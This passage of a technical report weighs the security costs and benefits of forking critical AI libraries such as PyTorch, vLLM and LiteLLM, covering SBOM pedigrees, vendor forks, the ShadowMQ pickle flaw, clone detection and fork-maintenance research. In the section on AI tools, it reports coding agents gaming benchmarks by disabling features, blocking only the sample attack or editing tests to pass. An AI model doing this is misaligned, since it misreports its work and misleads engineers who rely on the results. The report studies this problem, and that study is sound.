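  "name": "torch",
  "version": "2.5.1+corp.3",
  "purl": "pkg:pypi/torch@2.5.1%2Bcorp.3",
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      { "type": "library", "name": "torch", "version": "2.5.1" }
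    ],
    "patches": [
      {
        "type": "backport",
        "resolves": [
          { "type": "security", "id": "CVE-2025-32434" }
        ]
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The "%2B" in the package URL encodes a plus sign. The pedigree can also include the upstream commit and the text of each patch. SPDX records similar information as relationships, for example that one package descends from another or that a file is a patch for a package.

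A pedigree lets a company scan a fork under any name. A script can look up the ancestor, torch 2.5.1, list the flaws in every advisory that covers it, and remove those the company has marked "fixed" in a VEX statement. The remaining flaws still need a backport or an explanation. The company may have to write this script itself, because a scanner that matches only names and versions ignores the pedigree.

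The company should tie this VEX statement, like any other, to a single build. If 2.5.1+corp.2 lacks the `torch.load` fix and 2.5.1+corp.3 has it, a statement about "our PyTorch 2.5.1" would hide the flaw on any machine still running the older build.

Fixes to bundled code are harder to record. Chainguard sometimes updates a vulnerable library inside a Python package when nobody has reported a flaw in the package itself. It gives the updated package a new label but says it publishes no VEX entry, because the flaw belongs to the bundled library. Only a scanner that examines compiled files will detect the fix. An internal SBOM can record it by listing the bundled library as a separate component with its own version.

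### NVIDIA's PyTorch builds

NVIDIA distributes container images with its own builds of PyTorch, most of which have version numbers that look like upstream pre-releases. For example, NVIDIA's *PyTorch Release 26.06* lists version 2.13.0a0+8145d630e8 in the June 2026 image. The "a0" marks an early trial version of 2.13.0, and the characters after the plus sign identify a commit. NVIDIA takes PyTorch's code before the official release, so its customers get support for new GPUs sooner.

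Scanners can give different results for these version numbers. NVIDIA's *PyG Release 25.01*, the notes for a related container, lists PyTorch 2.6.0a0+df5bbc0 for November 2024 and 2.6.0a0+ecf3bae40a for January 2025. A scanner that sorts versions would report both for the `torch.load` flaw, while one that uses Python's requirement rules would report neither. OSV's entry for the flaw, *CVE-2025-32434*, lists eight release candidates of 2.6.0 as affected, but that doesn't show whether either NVIDIA build contains the fix.

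An engineer can use Git to check whether the history of the commit in the label includes the upstream fix. If it doesn't, NVIDIA may still have copied the fix in under a different commit, so the engineer should also read the source code. The June image includes the complete PyTorch source.

Some labels also identify the container release, such as 2.10.0a0+b4e4ee81d3.nv25.12, which a user reported in *Effective PyTorch and CUDA*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum. Commit identifiers have no meaningful order, so without the date nobody can tell from the label which of two builds is newer.

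NVIDIA gives other packages version labels much like those of an internal fork. In one long-term PyTorch image, NVIDIA fixed a flaw in the packaging tool setuptools in a version labeled 70.3.0+soss.1. The upstream fix came in 78.1.1, so a scanner that compares only version numbers would still raise an alert. NVIDIA publishes VEX documents for some of these findings, which customers can download with the scan results. Operators who use the image should load those documents into their own scanners before investigating alerts.

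### Intel's vLLM fork

Intel makes accelerators called Gaudi, which can run language models in place of GPUs. It maintained a public fork of vLLM to support them under HabanaAI, the GitHub account of Habana Labs, a chip company Intel bought in 2019. Release names such as *v0.7.2+Gaudi-1.21.0* combined the upstream vLLM version with the Gaudi software version. Intel later replaced the fork with a plug-in.

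| Arrangement | Upstream vLLM version | Gaudi software |
|---|---|---|
| Fork | 0.6.6.post1 | 1.20.0 |
| Fork | 0.7.2 | 1.21.0 |
| Fork | 0.9.0.1 | 1.22.0 |
| Plug-in | 0.11.2 | 1.22.2 and 1.23.0 |
| Plug-in | 0.13.0 | 1.23.0 |
| Plug-in | 0.21.0 | 1.24.0 |

According to HabanaAI's *vLLM with Intel® Gaudi® AI Accelerators*, Intel timed the fork's stable releases to match its Gaudi software releases rather than vLLM's. A security fix in vLLM could therefore reach users of the stable fork only when Intel backported it or moved to a newer vLLM version. The release labels show which upstream version each release started from, but not which later fixes Intel had added.

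The fork also had a dependency that needed upkeep. In Red Hat's *Onboard vllm-hpu-extension*, an engineer noted that the Gaudi version of vLLM required a particular commit of an Intel extension, and that its PyPI package was out of date. Red Hat had to build the extension from source and planned to ask Intel about long-term maintenance. An inventory of the fork should include that commit as well as the vLLM version.

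vLLM's developers had meanwhile designed a way for hardware makers to add support from outside the main code. Intel's team released an early plug-in in June 2025 and a version for production use that November, according to vLLM. vLLM's *Release Notes* state that the plug-in matched the fork's features, and they urge the fork's users to plan their move. HabanaAI's *vllm-fork* carries a matching notice that the fork would reach its end of life with Gaudi software 1.23.0 and remain only for older uses until 1.24.0.

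With the plug-in, vLLM's developers fix the main engine, and vLLM's *Overview* names Intel's Gaudi team as responsible for the plug-in. An operator no longer has to wait for Intel to merge every upstream change into a copy of vLLM, but the plug-in and the engine still have to be compatible. vLLM describes plug-in 0.21.0 as a release for vLLM 0.21.0, so an operator who needs a fix from a later vLLM version has to check that the plug-in works with it. The plug-in probably leaves a shorter patch gap than the fork does.

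Moving to a plug-in also takes work, and companies that have built more on a fork have more to redo when it ends. Amazon Web Services is replacing an older vLLM integration for its Trainium chips with a plug-in. Its *How to migrate from NxD Inference to vLLM Neuron* tells operators to translate their settings, check the model's accuracy and measure its speed. Teams that wrote their own model designs for the old integration have to implement them again.

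AMD keeps forks of PyTorch and vLLM on GitHub, where its engineers prepare changes for AMD's GPUs. Both upstream projects also support those GPUs, so many users can install the upstream version. A company that uses AMD's fork for a feature not yet available upstream depends on AMD for security fixes until it switches to the upstream version.

### Copied code in ShadowMQ

Intel's customers knew they were using a fork of vLLM. In contrast, no package list mentioned the copied files in the inference engines affected by ShadowMQ, Oligo's name for the unsafe pickle code that spread between these engines. The affected projects responded in different ways.

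| Project | CVE | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made its newer V1 engine the default instead of V0 |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check on who sent each message |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack |
| SGLang | None listed by Oligo | Incomplete fixes |
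| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None listed by Oligo | No fix |

Replacing pickle with a format such as JSON or msgpack is the most thorough fix, because reading those formats doesn't run code. NVIDIA's check uses an HMAC, a short tag computed from the message and a secret key. It blocks messages from senders who don't have the key, but offers no protection if an attacker obtains it.

vLLM's response was of little use to projects that had copied its code. Its developers moved users to a different engine, so there was no short patch for SGLang to copy. SGLang's developers had to write their own repair for code that had started in someone else's project. An organisation with a diverged fork faces the same task.

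Severity scores were also inconsistent. The Hacker News gives the Llama Stack flaw two scores, 6.3 and 9.3, and SGLang and Sarathi-Serve had no CVE to score. A team that prioritized by score might have fixed one copy immediately and left another for months.

Oligo Security found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet by searching for the bytes that begin every ZeroMQ exchange. Some clearly belonged to production inference servers, and some operators had exposed connections that they probably meant to keep on a private network. The search does not show how many were vulnerable, since many programs use ZeroMQ without pickle.

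### How to find copied code

The easiest method is a text search. A search for "adapted from" or "copied from" would have found SGLang's vulnerable file in seconds, because its opening comment credited vLLM. A search for the dangerous function also works, if the engineer knows which names to include. The unsafe code called `recv_pyobj`, a ZeroMQ function that passes each message to pickle, so an engine could use pickle without the word appearing in its own code.

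Code-clone detection can find copies without such clues. A clone detector removes comments and spacing, replaces variable names with a standard placeholder, and splits the code into tokens, which are its individual words and symbols. It computes a hash for every run of, say, five tokens, and looks for other files that share many of those hashes. After a flaw in vLLM becomes public, an operator could compare the vulnerable function with all the source code in its containers.

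A function of 60 tokens contains 56 runs of five consecutive tokens. If a programmer changes one token in the middle, five runs change and the other 51 (91%) still match. If the programmer changes ten tokens far apart, up to 50 runs change, and as few as six (11%) still match. With runs of three tokens, at least 28 of the 58 runs (48%) would still match after the same ten edits, so the operator would miss fewer edited copies. But shorter runs also produce more matches between unrelated functions, which gives the operator more false alarms to read.

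The tool should also compare each match with the repaired function. A fix of one or two lines leaves most of the runs unchanged, so without this comparison the tool would report patched copies as vulnerable. The comparison works for a small upstream patch but not for vLLM's change of engine, which left no repaired version of the same function.

Token matching will miss code that a programmer has rewritten from the same idea, as Modular may have done when it borrowed logic from vLLM and SGLang. Data-flow analysis is more suitable because it follows data through the program and reports any route from a network connection to pickle, wherever the code came from. Oligo notes that AI coding tools also repeat common but unsafe examples, so the same flaw can appear in a project that copied nothing from another engine.

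Ready-made scanners can struggle to identify copied projects. In February 2024 a developer tested osv-scanner, Google's tool for matching software with OSV's records, on the third-party code in the browser engine WebKit. According to Google's *Issues*, the tool's bug tracker, the scanner failed to identify the graphics library ANGLE and the video-calling library WebRTC. It also mistook two testing tools, gmock and gtest, for a project called valijson, so an advisory search based on that result would have looked for flaws in valijson instead.

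An engineer who confirms that a file was copied should add it to the SBOM and list the original project and commit as its ancestor. When vLLM next publishes an advisory, a search that includes ancestors will also find the copied file in SGLang.

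## The case for and against forking a critical library

Searching for copied code helps companies that already have forks, including accidental ones. Before creating a new fork, a company has to decide whether the benefits justify maintaining it indefinitely. This decision mostly comes up for critical libraries, which handle model weights, keys or customers' requests and would be hard to replace quickly. The arguments here assume a fork with carried patches.

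### Control over what enters

Anyone who can publish a new version of a package can run code on the machines that install it. A company's internal fork changes only when one of its engineers merges something into it. If both of these are true, an attacker who takes over the upstream project still has to get a change past an engineer before it reaches the company's servers.

A hash-checked lock file gives much the same protection as a fork for far less work. LiteLLM says its official Docker image was unaffected by the March attack because the image used pinned dependencies.

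But a lock file only lets a company choose between whole releases. The company will eventually need a security fix, and the release that contains it may include thousands of other changed lines. With a fork, an engineer can review and merge only the fix, which may be ten lines long. This advantage disappears if nobody reads the changes. A script that merged every upstream commit overnight would let in a malicious commit sooner than a lock file would.

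A fork also covers only one library. A forked gateway still installs its transitive dependencies from PyPI, so the company needs the lock file anyway. Pinning provides most of the control, and a fork also lets the company decide what each update contains.

### A smaller attack surface

Large libraries have many features that a given company never uses. Attackers can still exploit flaws in those features if they can reach the code, as Log4Shell showed. Deleting an unused feature removes its flaws, including those nobody has found yet. For its third security level, RAND similarly recommends that any code that reads model weights offer only simple forms of access and use as little outside code as possible.

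Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues (2025), in *Did You Forkget It?*, looked for public forks that had missed security fixes. At one stage they had 1,040 cases in which a popular fork seemed to lack a fix for a serious flaw. They set aside 43% of these because the fork was missing at least one file that the fix changed, which they took to mean that it was probably unaffected. They didn't test that assumption, and a fork can lose one file but keep the vulnerable code in another.

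If a company deletes code from its fork, upstream fixes may no longer apply to what remains. The fork would then still contain publicly known flaws, even if the deletion had removed some undiscovered ones. The company can instead switch off many features in a settings file without changing any code.

How much work a deletion creates depends on where in the code it is made. If engineers remove a whole file and upstream later changes it, Git reports a conflict, and they can delete the file again in seconds. If they cut a feature out of functions the company still uses, they may have to adapt every later fix to those functions by hand. Turning the feature off in a settings file takes less work than either, but the code stays on the machine, where a mistaken setting can turn the feature back on. A company should therefore start with settings and firewalls, and delete whole files only where the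 remaining risk is high.

### Fixing a flaw before upstream does

People sometimes know about a flaw in a library before the maintainers release a fix, and a company that can build the library itself can install its own fix that day. drago-balto proposed a few-line fix for redis-py three days before the ChatGPT incident. Ray's developers disputed that the lack of a password was a flaw, and added token authentication only two years later. A fork could have added it much sooner.

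Sometimes upstream maintainers never fix a flaw. *Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a serious flaw in a family of forked Rust libraries for unpacking archives. The maintainers of tokio-tar, the most widely used of these forks, had effectively abandoned it. Astral, the company behind the installer uv, maintained another fork and repaired that one. Users of tokio-tar had to switch to Astral's fork because they couldn't get a patch for tokio-tar.

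A company doesn't need a permanent fork for such emergencies, since it can run a patched copy for a week and then return to upstream. Its own patch may also fail, as the redis-py maintainers' first fix did.

A temporary patch is quick only if the company already knows how to build, test and install the library. For PyTorch, working that out during an incident could take longer than waiting for the official release. The easiest way to prepare is to practise building the unmodified upstream version and fork it only when an emergency requires it.

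### Fixes that never reach the fork

A new fork contains every flaw the upstream library had when it was copied. Upstream's later public fixes show attackers where those flaws are, which can make a fork that hasn't applied them easier to attack.

Lefeuvre and colleagues measured how often forks lack fixes for known flaws. They started with 7,162 repositories that had flaws listed in OSV's database, and used an archive of public code to trace which later copies contained each flaw but not its fix. They found 2.2 million forks with affected code somewhere in their history. In 1.7 million of them, the newest version of at least one branch still seemed to lack a fix.

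Most of those forks probably have no users, so the researchers looked only at serious flaws in popular, recently active forks. They also dropped advisories that didn't identify the exact fix. This left 195 fork-and-flaw pairs across 41 forks. They read the code for each pair and found the fix missing in 135 (69%). Maintainers replied about 13 of these and confirmed nine. Sony's community version of the Linux kernel for its phones had fixes within days, but most of the maintainers who replied said they lacked the people to keep up.

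The 69% figure is the share of suspected cases that turned out to be real, not the rate at which forks miss fixes. One fork accounted for 100 of the 195 pairs. Without the two most extreme forks, the share falls to 60%. The researchers checked only whether the fix was absent, not whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. For an estimate of how many forks are affected, Lefeuvre and colleagues cite an earlier study of two blockchain projects, in which 13 of 16 forks had unpatched flaws.

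Zhu and colleagues studied 3,820 active forks of popular GitHub projects. They reviewed 153 cases in which a fork had made a security-related change that another repository in the same family seemed to need. In 83 of them (54%), the other repository lacked the change. Because the changes started in forks, some of the repositories without them were the upstream projects. Some of the changes added general protections rather than repairing a known flaw.

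The researchers then tracked 33,767 changes from the day a programmer wrote them to the day the last fork adopted them. The median delay was about three days, but a tenth of the changes took more than 50 days. Nearly three quarters of the total delay came after upstream had accepted the changes, while forks were slow to adopt them. The true delays are longer, because these figures exclude changes that no fork ever adopted.

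Supporters of forking can fairly answer that many public forks depend on volunteers, whereas a company can pay someone to watch for fixes. An old pinned version of the upstream library also misses fixes, but a scanner will usually flag it. The scanner may overlook a fork whose name or version number has changed.

Paid staff miss fixes too. On 3 September 2026, engineers at LiteLLM merged a fix for a memory fault into their main code. Two days later, the company declared version 1.100.0 stable without copying the fix into it. One customer's gateways then ran out of memory dozens of times between 7 and 9 September, when a model provider kept failing while Redis was unreachable. LiteLLM's engineers had written the fix and controlled both copies of the code. A company that follows someone else's project has less warning that there is a fix to copy.

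### Fewer outside reviewers

Thousands of people use a popular library, and some of them report its flaws. Only a company's own engineers see the changes in its private fork, so a mistake there is likely to last longer. Even public forks get little review from the original maintainers. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the typical fork had offered only about 7% of its changes to the upstream project.

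The code in a fork that the company hasn't changed still benefits from outside reports, as long as someone follows them. Having many users also protects a library less than it seems to. Users had reported the redis-py fault months before it affected ChatGPT, and the XZ backdoor was public for about five weeks before it was discovered.

Even so, a short change can break a protection elsewhere in the code. RAND advises most organisations at its two lowest security levels to use existing authentication software unmodified, because their own changes are more likely to introduce flaws than to fix known ones. From the third level up, it considers more custom work worthwhile if it builds on established software. Authentication is unusually easy to get wrong, so the advice applies less strongly to a patch that only removes support for an unused file format. A company can limit the risk by keeping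 its patches few and short, and by paying outsiders to review those that affect passwords, encryption or network connections.

### A cost that returns every year

Someone has to backport fixes, test the fork and regularly rebase it, which means reapplying the company's changes to a newer upstream version. The figures below are assumptions for one large library, not measurements.

| Task | Assumption | Engineer-days a year |
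|---|---|---|
| Backports | 24 at 2 days each | 48 |
| Rebases | 4 at 15 days each | 60 |
| Testing | Fixed amount | 60 |
| Total | | 168 |

With 220 working days in a year, this is about three quarters of one engineer's time. The company needs at least two people who know the fork, because an urgent fix may arrive while one of them is on holiday. Ten such forks would need seven to eight full-time engineers.

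One fork costs $252,000 a year at an assumed $1,500 a day. If a serious break-in would cost $2 million, as in the earlier example about update delays, the fork pays for itself only if it lowers the yearly chance of a break-in by about 13 percentage points. Few libraries are likely to pose that much risk on their own, but stolen model weights could cost far more than $2 million.

This overstates the extra cost, because a company using the upstream version also has to test updates and adapt its programs to them. If 30 of the testing days and 20 of the rebase days would be necessary anyway, the fork adds 118 days, or $177,000, and the break-even point falls to about nine percentage points. But the cost recurs every year, and a company that stops paying it ends up with the kind of neglected fork that Lefeuvre and colleagues found.

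### What AI tools change

AI tools can do some of this work, and they suit backporting better than most kinds of repair. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how programmers find and fix bugs in operating system kernels, explains that the original patch already contains the correct fix, so the tool only has to adapt it. When language models had to write their own repairs for 80 difficult kernel crashes, they fixed at most 6%.

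The most detailed measurements come from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting*. They tested four tools on 634 real security backports in C and C++, all from 2024 or later. They compared each result with the developers' own backport and reviewed close matches by hand. PortGPT, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, performed best.

| What the target code needed | Cases | PortGPT's success rate |
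|---|---|---|
| The same patch | 162 | 85.2% |
| The same patch in a different place | 297 | 74.4% |
| Different names or similar small edits | 79 | 49.4% |
| Different logic or structure | 96 | 24.0% |

These results support keeping a fork close to upstream, since PortGPT worked best where the code had changed least. It still failed on about 15% of the patches that needed no adaptation, so an engineer should try Git on those first. Its success rate also fell as patches touched more files, from 74.1% for changes to a single file to 26.3% for changes to more than five.

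Each attempt took an average of 2.2 minutes and cost $0.38. Yang and colleagues were able to build 45 of the cases and run a sample attack and the developers' tests on them. PortGPT's patch stopped the attack and passed the tests in 36 of the 45. These 45 cases may not represent the ones that the researchers couldn't build and test.

On another benchmark, *BackportBench* (2025), an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 completed 70.8% of backports across Python, Java and JavaScript, according to the projects' tests. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are both far behind the best models of late 2026, so current tools should do better than these figures.

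A high score can still be misleading. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) warns that an agent can pass a security test by disabling the affected feature or blocking only the sample attack. Scores also depend on how strictly the patches are judged. FixMorph, an older tool without a language model, backported 75% of 350 kernel patches in its developers' own evaluation. Yang and colleagues applied stricter rules to a different set of kernel patches and counted 28.1% as correct.

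Rebases are harder to automate because a new upstream version can break many things at once. *RepoRescue* (2026) tested whether agents could repair whole projects that had stopped working with newer software. The model GLM-5 succeeded on 51.3% of projects, but on only 29.5% after the researchers discarded its changes to the tests. GPT-5.2 kept 96% of its successes under the same rule. An engineer who gives a rebase to an agent should therefore check whether the agent has edited the tests, though some edits may be legitimate.

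In the cost example, suppose an AI tool attempts all 24 backports and succeeds with 16. An engineer spends half a day checking each attempt and two days on each of the eight failures. Backporting then takes 28 days instead of 48, and the total falls from 168 days to 148. The tool would cost about $9 a year at PortGPT's price. Even if every attempt succeeded, the total would be 132 days, because rebases and testing account for most of the work. Larger savings would require agents that can rebase and test reliably.

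AI is also helping people find more flaws. If the fork needed 48 backports a year instead of 24 and the tool had the same success rate, backporting would take 56 days. The total would be 176 days, slightly more than the original figure without AI.

### RAND's limits on outside software

The work of maintaining a fork is easier to justify for a company that expects a government to try to steal its model weights. RAND's 2024 benchmarks set increasingly strict limits on outside software for such companies.

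| Security level | Limits on outside software |
|---|---|
| 3 | The company tracks all software on its devices and blocks anything that breaks its rules. Suppliers that could reach sensitive material must be as secure as the company |
| 4 | Devices with sensitive access run only approved programs, normally after a thorough security review |
| 5 | The company builds all software itself or gets it from an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community |

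RAND judged that, at the fourth level, popular machine-learning platforms "likely would not pass a strict review" because they have so many dependencies. Securing such a platform or building its own would take a company a very large effort. The fourth level also requires all software to meet the third level of the SLSA build standard. RAND notes that this standard doesn't cover a program's dependencies, so the company has to check the whole dependency tree separately.

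None of this is a recommendation to fork PyTorch. A fork has the same dependencies as the original until someone removes them, so it would initially fail the same review. It could serve as a starting point for removing and checking code, but that would take much more work than the 168 days in the example.

The experts RAND consulted also disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the third level's measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable governments. RAND said the fifth level was not achievable at the time.

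Later proposals favour replacing risky libraries over copying them. In the essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, argues that companies won't invest enough in security on their own because they bear only part of the harm from a break-in. The essay proposes that US agencies help AI companies audit their software and its dependencies. It also proposes that DARPA, the defence research agency, develop ways to replace insecure dependencies with verified ones and to prove mathematically that important programs behave as intended.

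A group of about 50 people from AI companies, government and other industries is working on a technical standard for Security Level 5. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice falls short of that level. The group wants US AI companies to be able to reach it within three to six months of deciding to. A company could hardly write and check a replacement for PyTorch in that time, so it would have to prepare one in advance.

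### Alternatives to a fork

A company can get some of the benefits of a fork in other ways.

| Alternative | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing the change upstream | Upstream maintains it afterwards | Upstream may refuse or take months |
| Paying for backports | Someone else does most of the work | The supplier becomes another way in |
| Isolating the library | Limits the damage from unknown flaws | The flaw is still there |
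| Writing a small replacement | Removes the dependency | The company has to maintain its own code |

Contributing upstream is usually the best choice for a change that other users would want, as OpenAI did with redis-py. Zhu and colleagues found that upstream projects accepted 90% of the changes that forks submitted. In a sample of rejected changes, 17.3% had technical problems, nearly a quarter duplicated other work, and another quarter broke the project's submission rules. The 90% figure covers changes that people thought worth submitting, so it may not apply to everything in a private fork. The researchers also submitted 73 changes they had found in forks. By the time of publication, projects had accepted three and most of the others were still waiting, so a company may have to carry its own patch for a while.

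Paid backports suit a company that can't move to a new version but doesn't want to maintain a fork. The company should check which flaws the supplier covers, since some suppliers, such as Chainguard, skip the less severe ones. The supplier can put code on the company's servers, so an attacker who breaks into the supplier may be able to do the same.

Isolation means running a library where an attacker who takes it over can reach very little. A service could decode customers' images in a separate process that has no keys and no internet connection. One of RAND's suggestions for protecting model weights is to let researchers run any code on a protected server but limit how much data can leave it. At RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, an attacker who exploited an unknown flaw in PyTorch on that server could copy about 3.5 gigabytes a year and would need nearly 300 years to copy a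 one-terabyte model.

RAND recommends a wide safety margin because a thief might compress the weights or need only part of them. The limit is too low for a public chat service, and it wouldn't stop an attacker from damaging the model. But the limit works against flaws in every library on the server, whereas a fork protects against flaws in only one.

### LiteLLM and the mistralai package

Replacing a library with a small alternative makes sense when a company uses only a few of its features. On 11 May 2026 attackers published a malicious version (2.4.6) of mistralai, Mistral AI's official Python package for using its models. It stole cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and API keys when a program on Linux imported it. LiteLLM attributes the release to TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack on LiteLLM's own package. The same campaign affected more than 170 npm packages.

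LiteLLM's programmers wrote their own code to call Mistral's models through httpx, a general Python library for web requests. LiteLLM never installed or imported the mistralai package, so the attack didn't affect it. A customer who had separately installed the malicious version on the same machine was still at risk.

A fork of mistralai or a lock file written before 11 May could also have kept the malicious release out, but the company would have had to keep either one up to date. LiteLLM had no mistralai package to update. It uses the same approach for every other model provider, so it doesn't depend on a separate package for each. The company didn't say it chose this design for security. The design also concentrates risk in httpx, because a malicious release of that library could affect connections to every provider.

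Because LiteLLM writes its own requests, it also has to keep up with changes at each provider. In July 2026 its engineers changed how the gateway arranged some messages to Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon's cloud. According to LiteLLM, the change interfered with prompt caching, which saves money by reusing work on text the model has already processed. Affected customers still got correct answers, but their daily spending doubled or tripled until a fix arrived on 10 July. LiteLLM partly blamed a poorly documented change in how Claude models and Anthropic's coding tool used those messages. Anthropic's own package might not have prevented the fault, but a company that writes its own replacement has to notice such changes itself.
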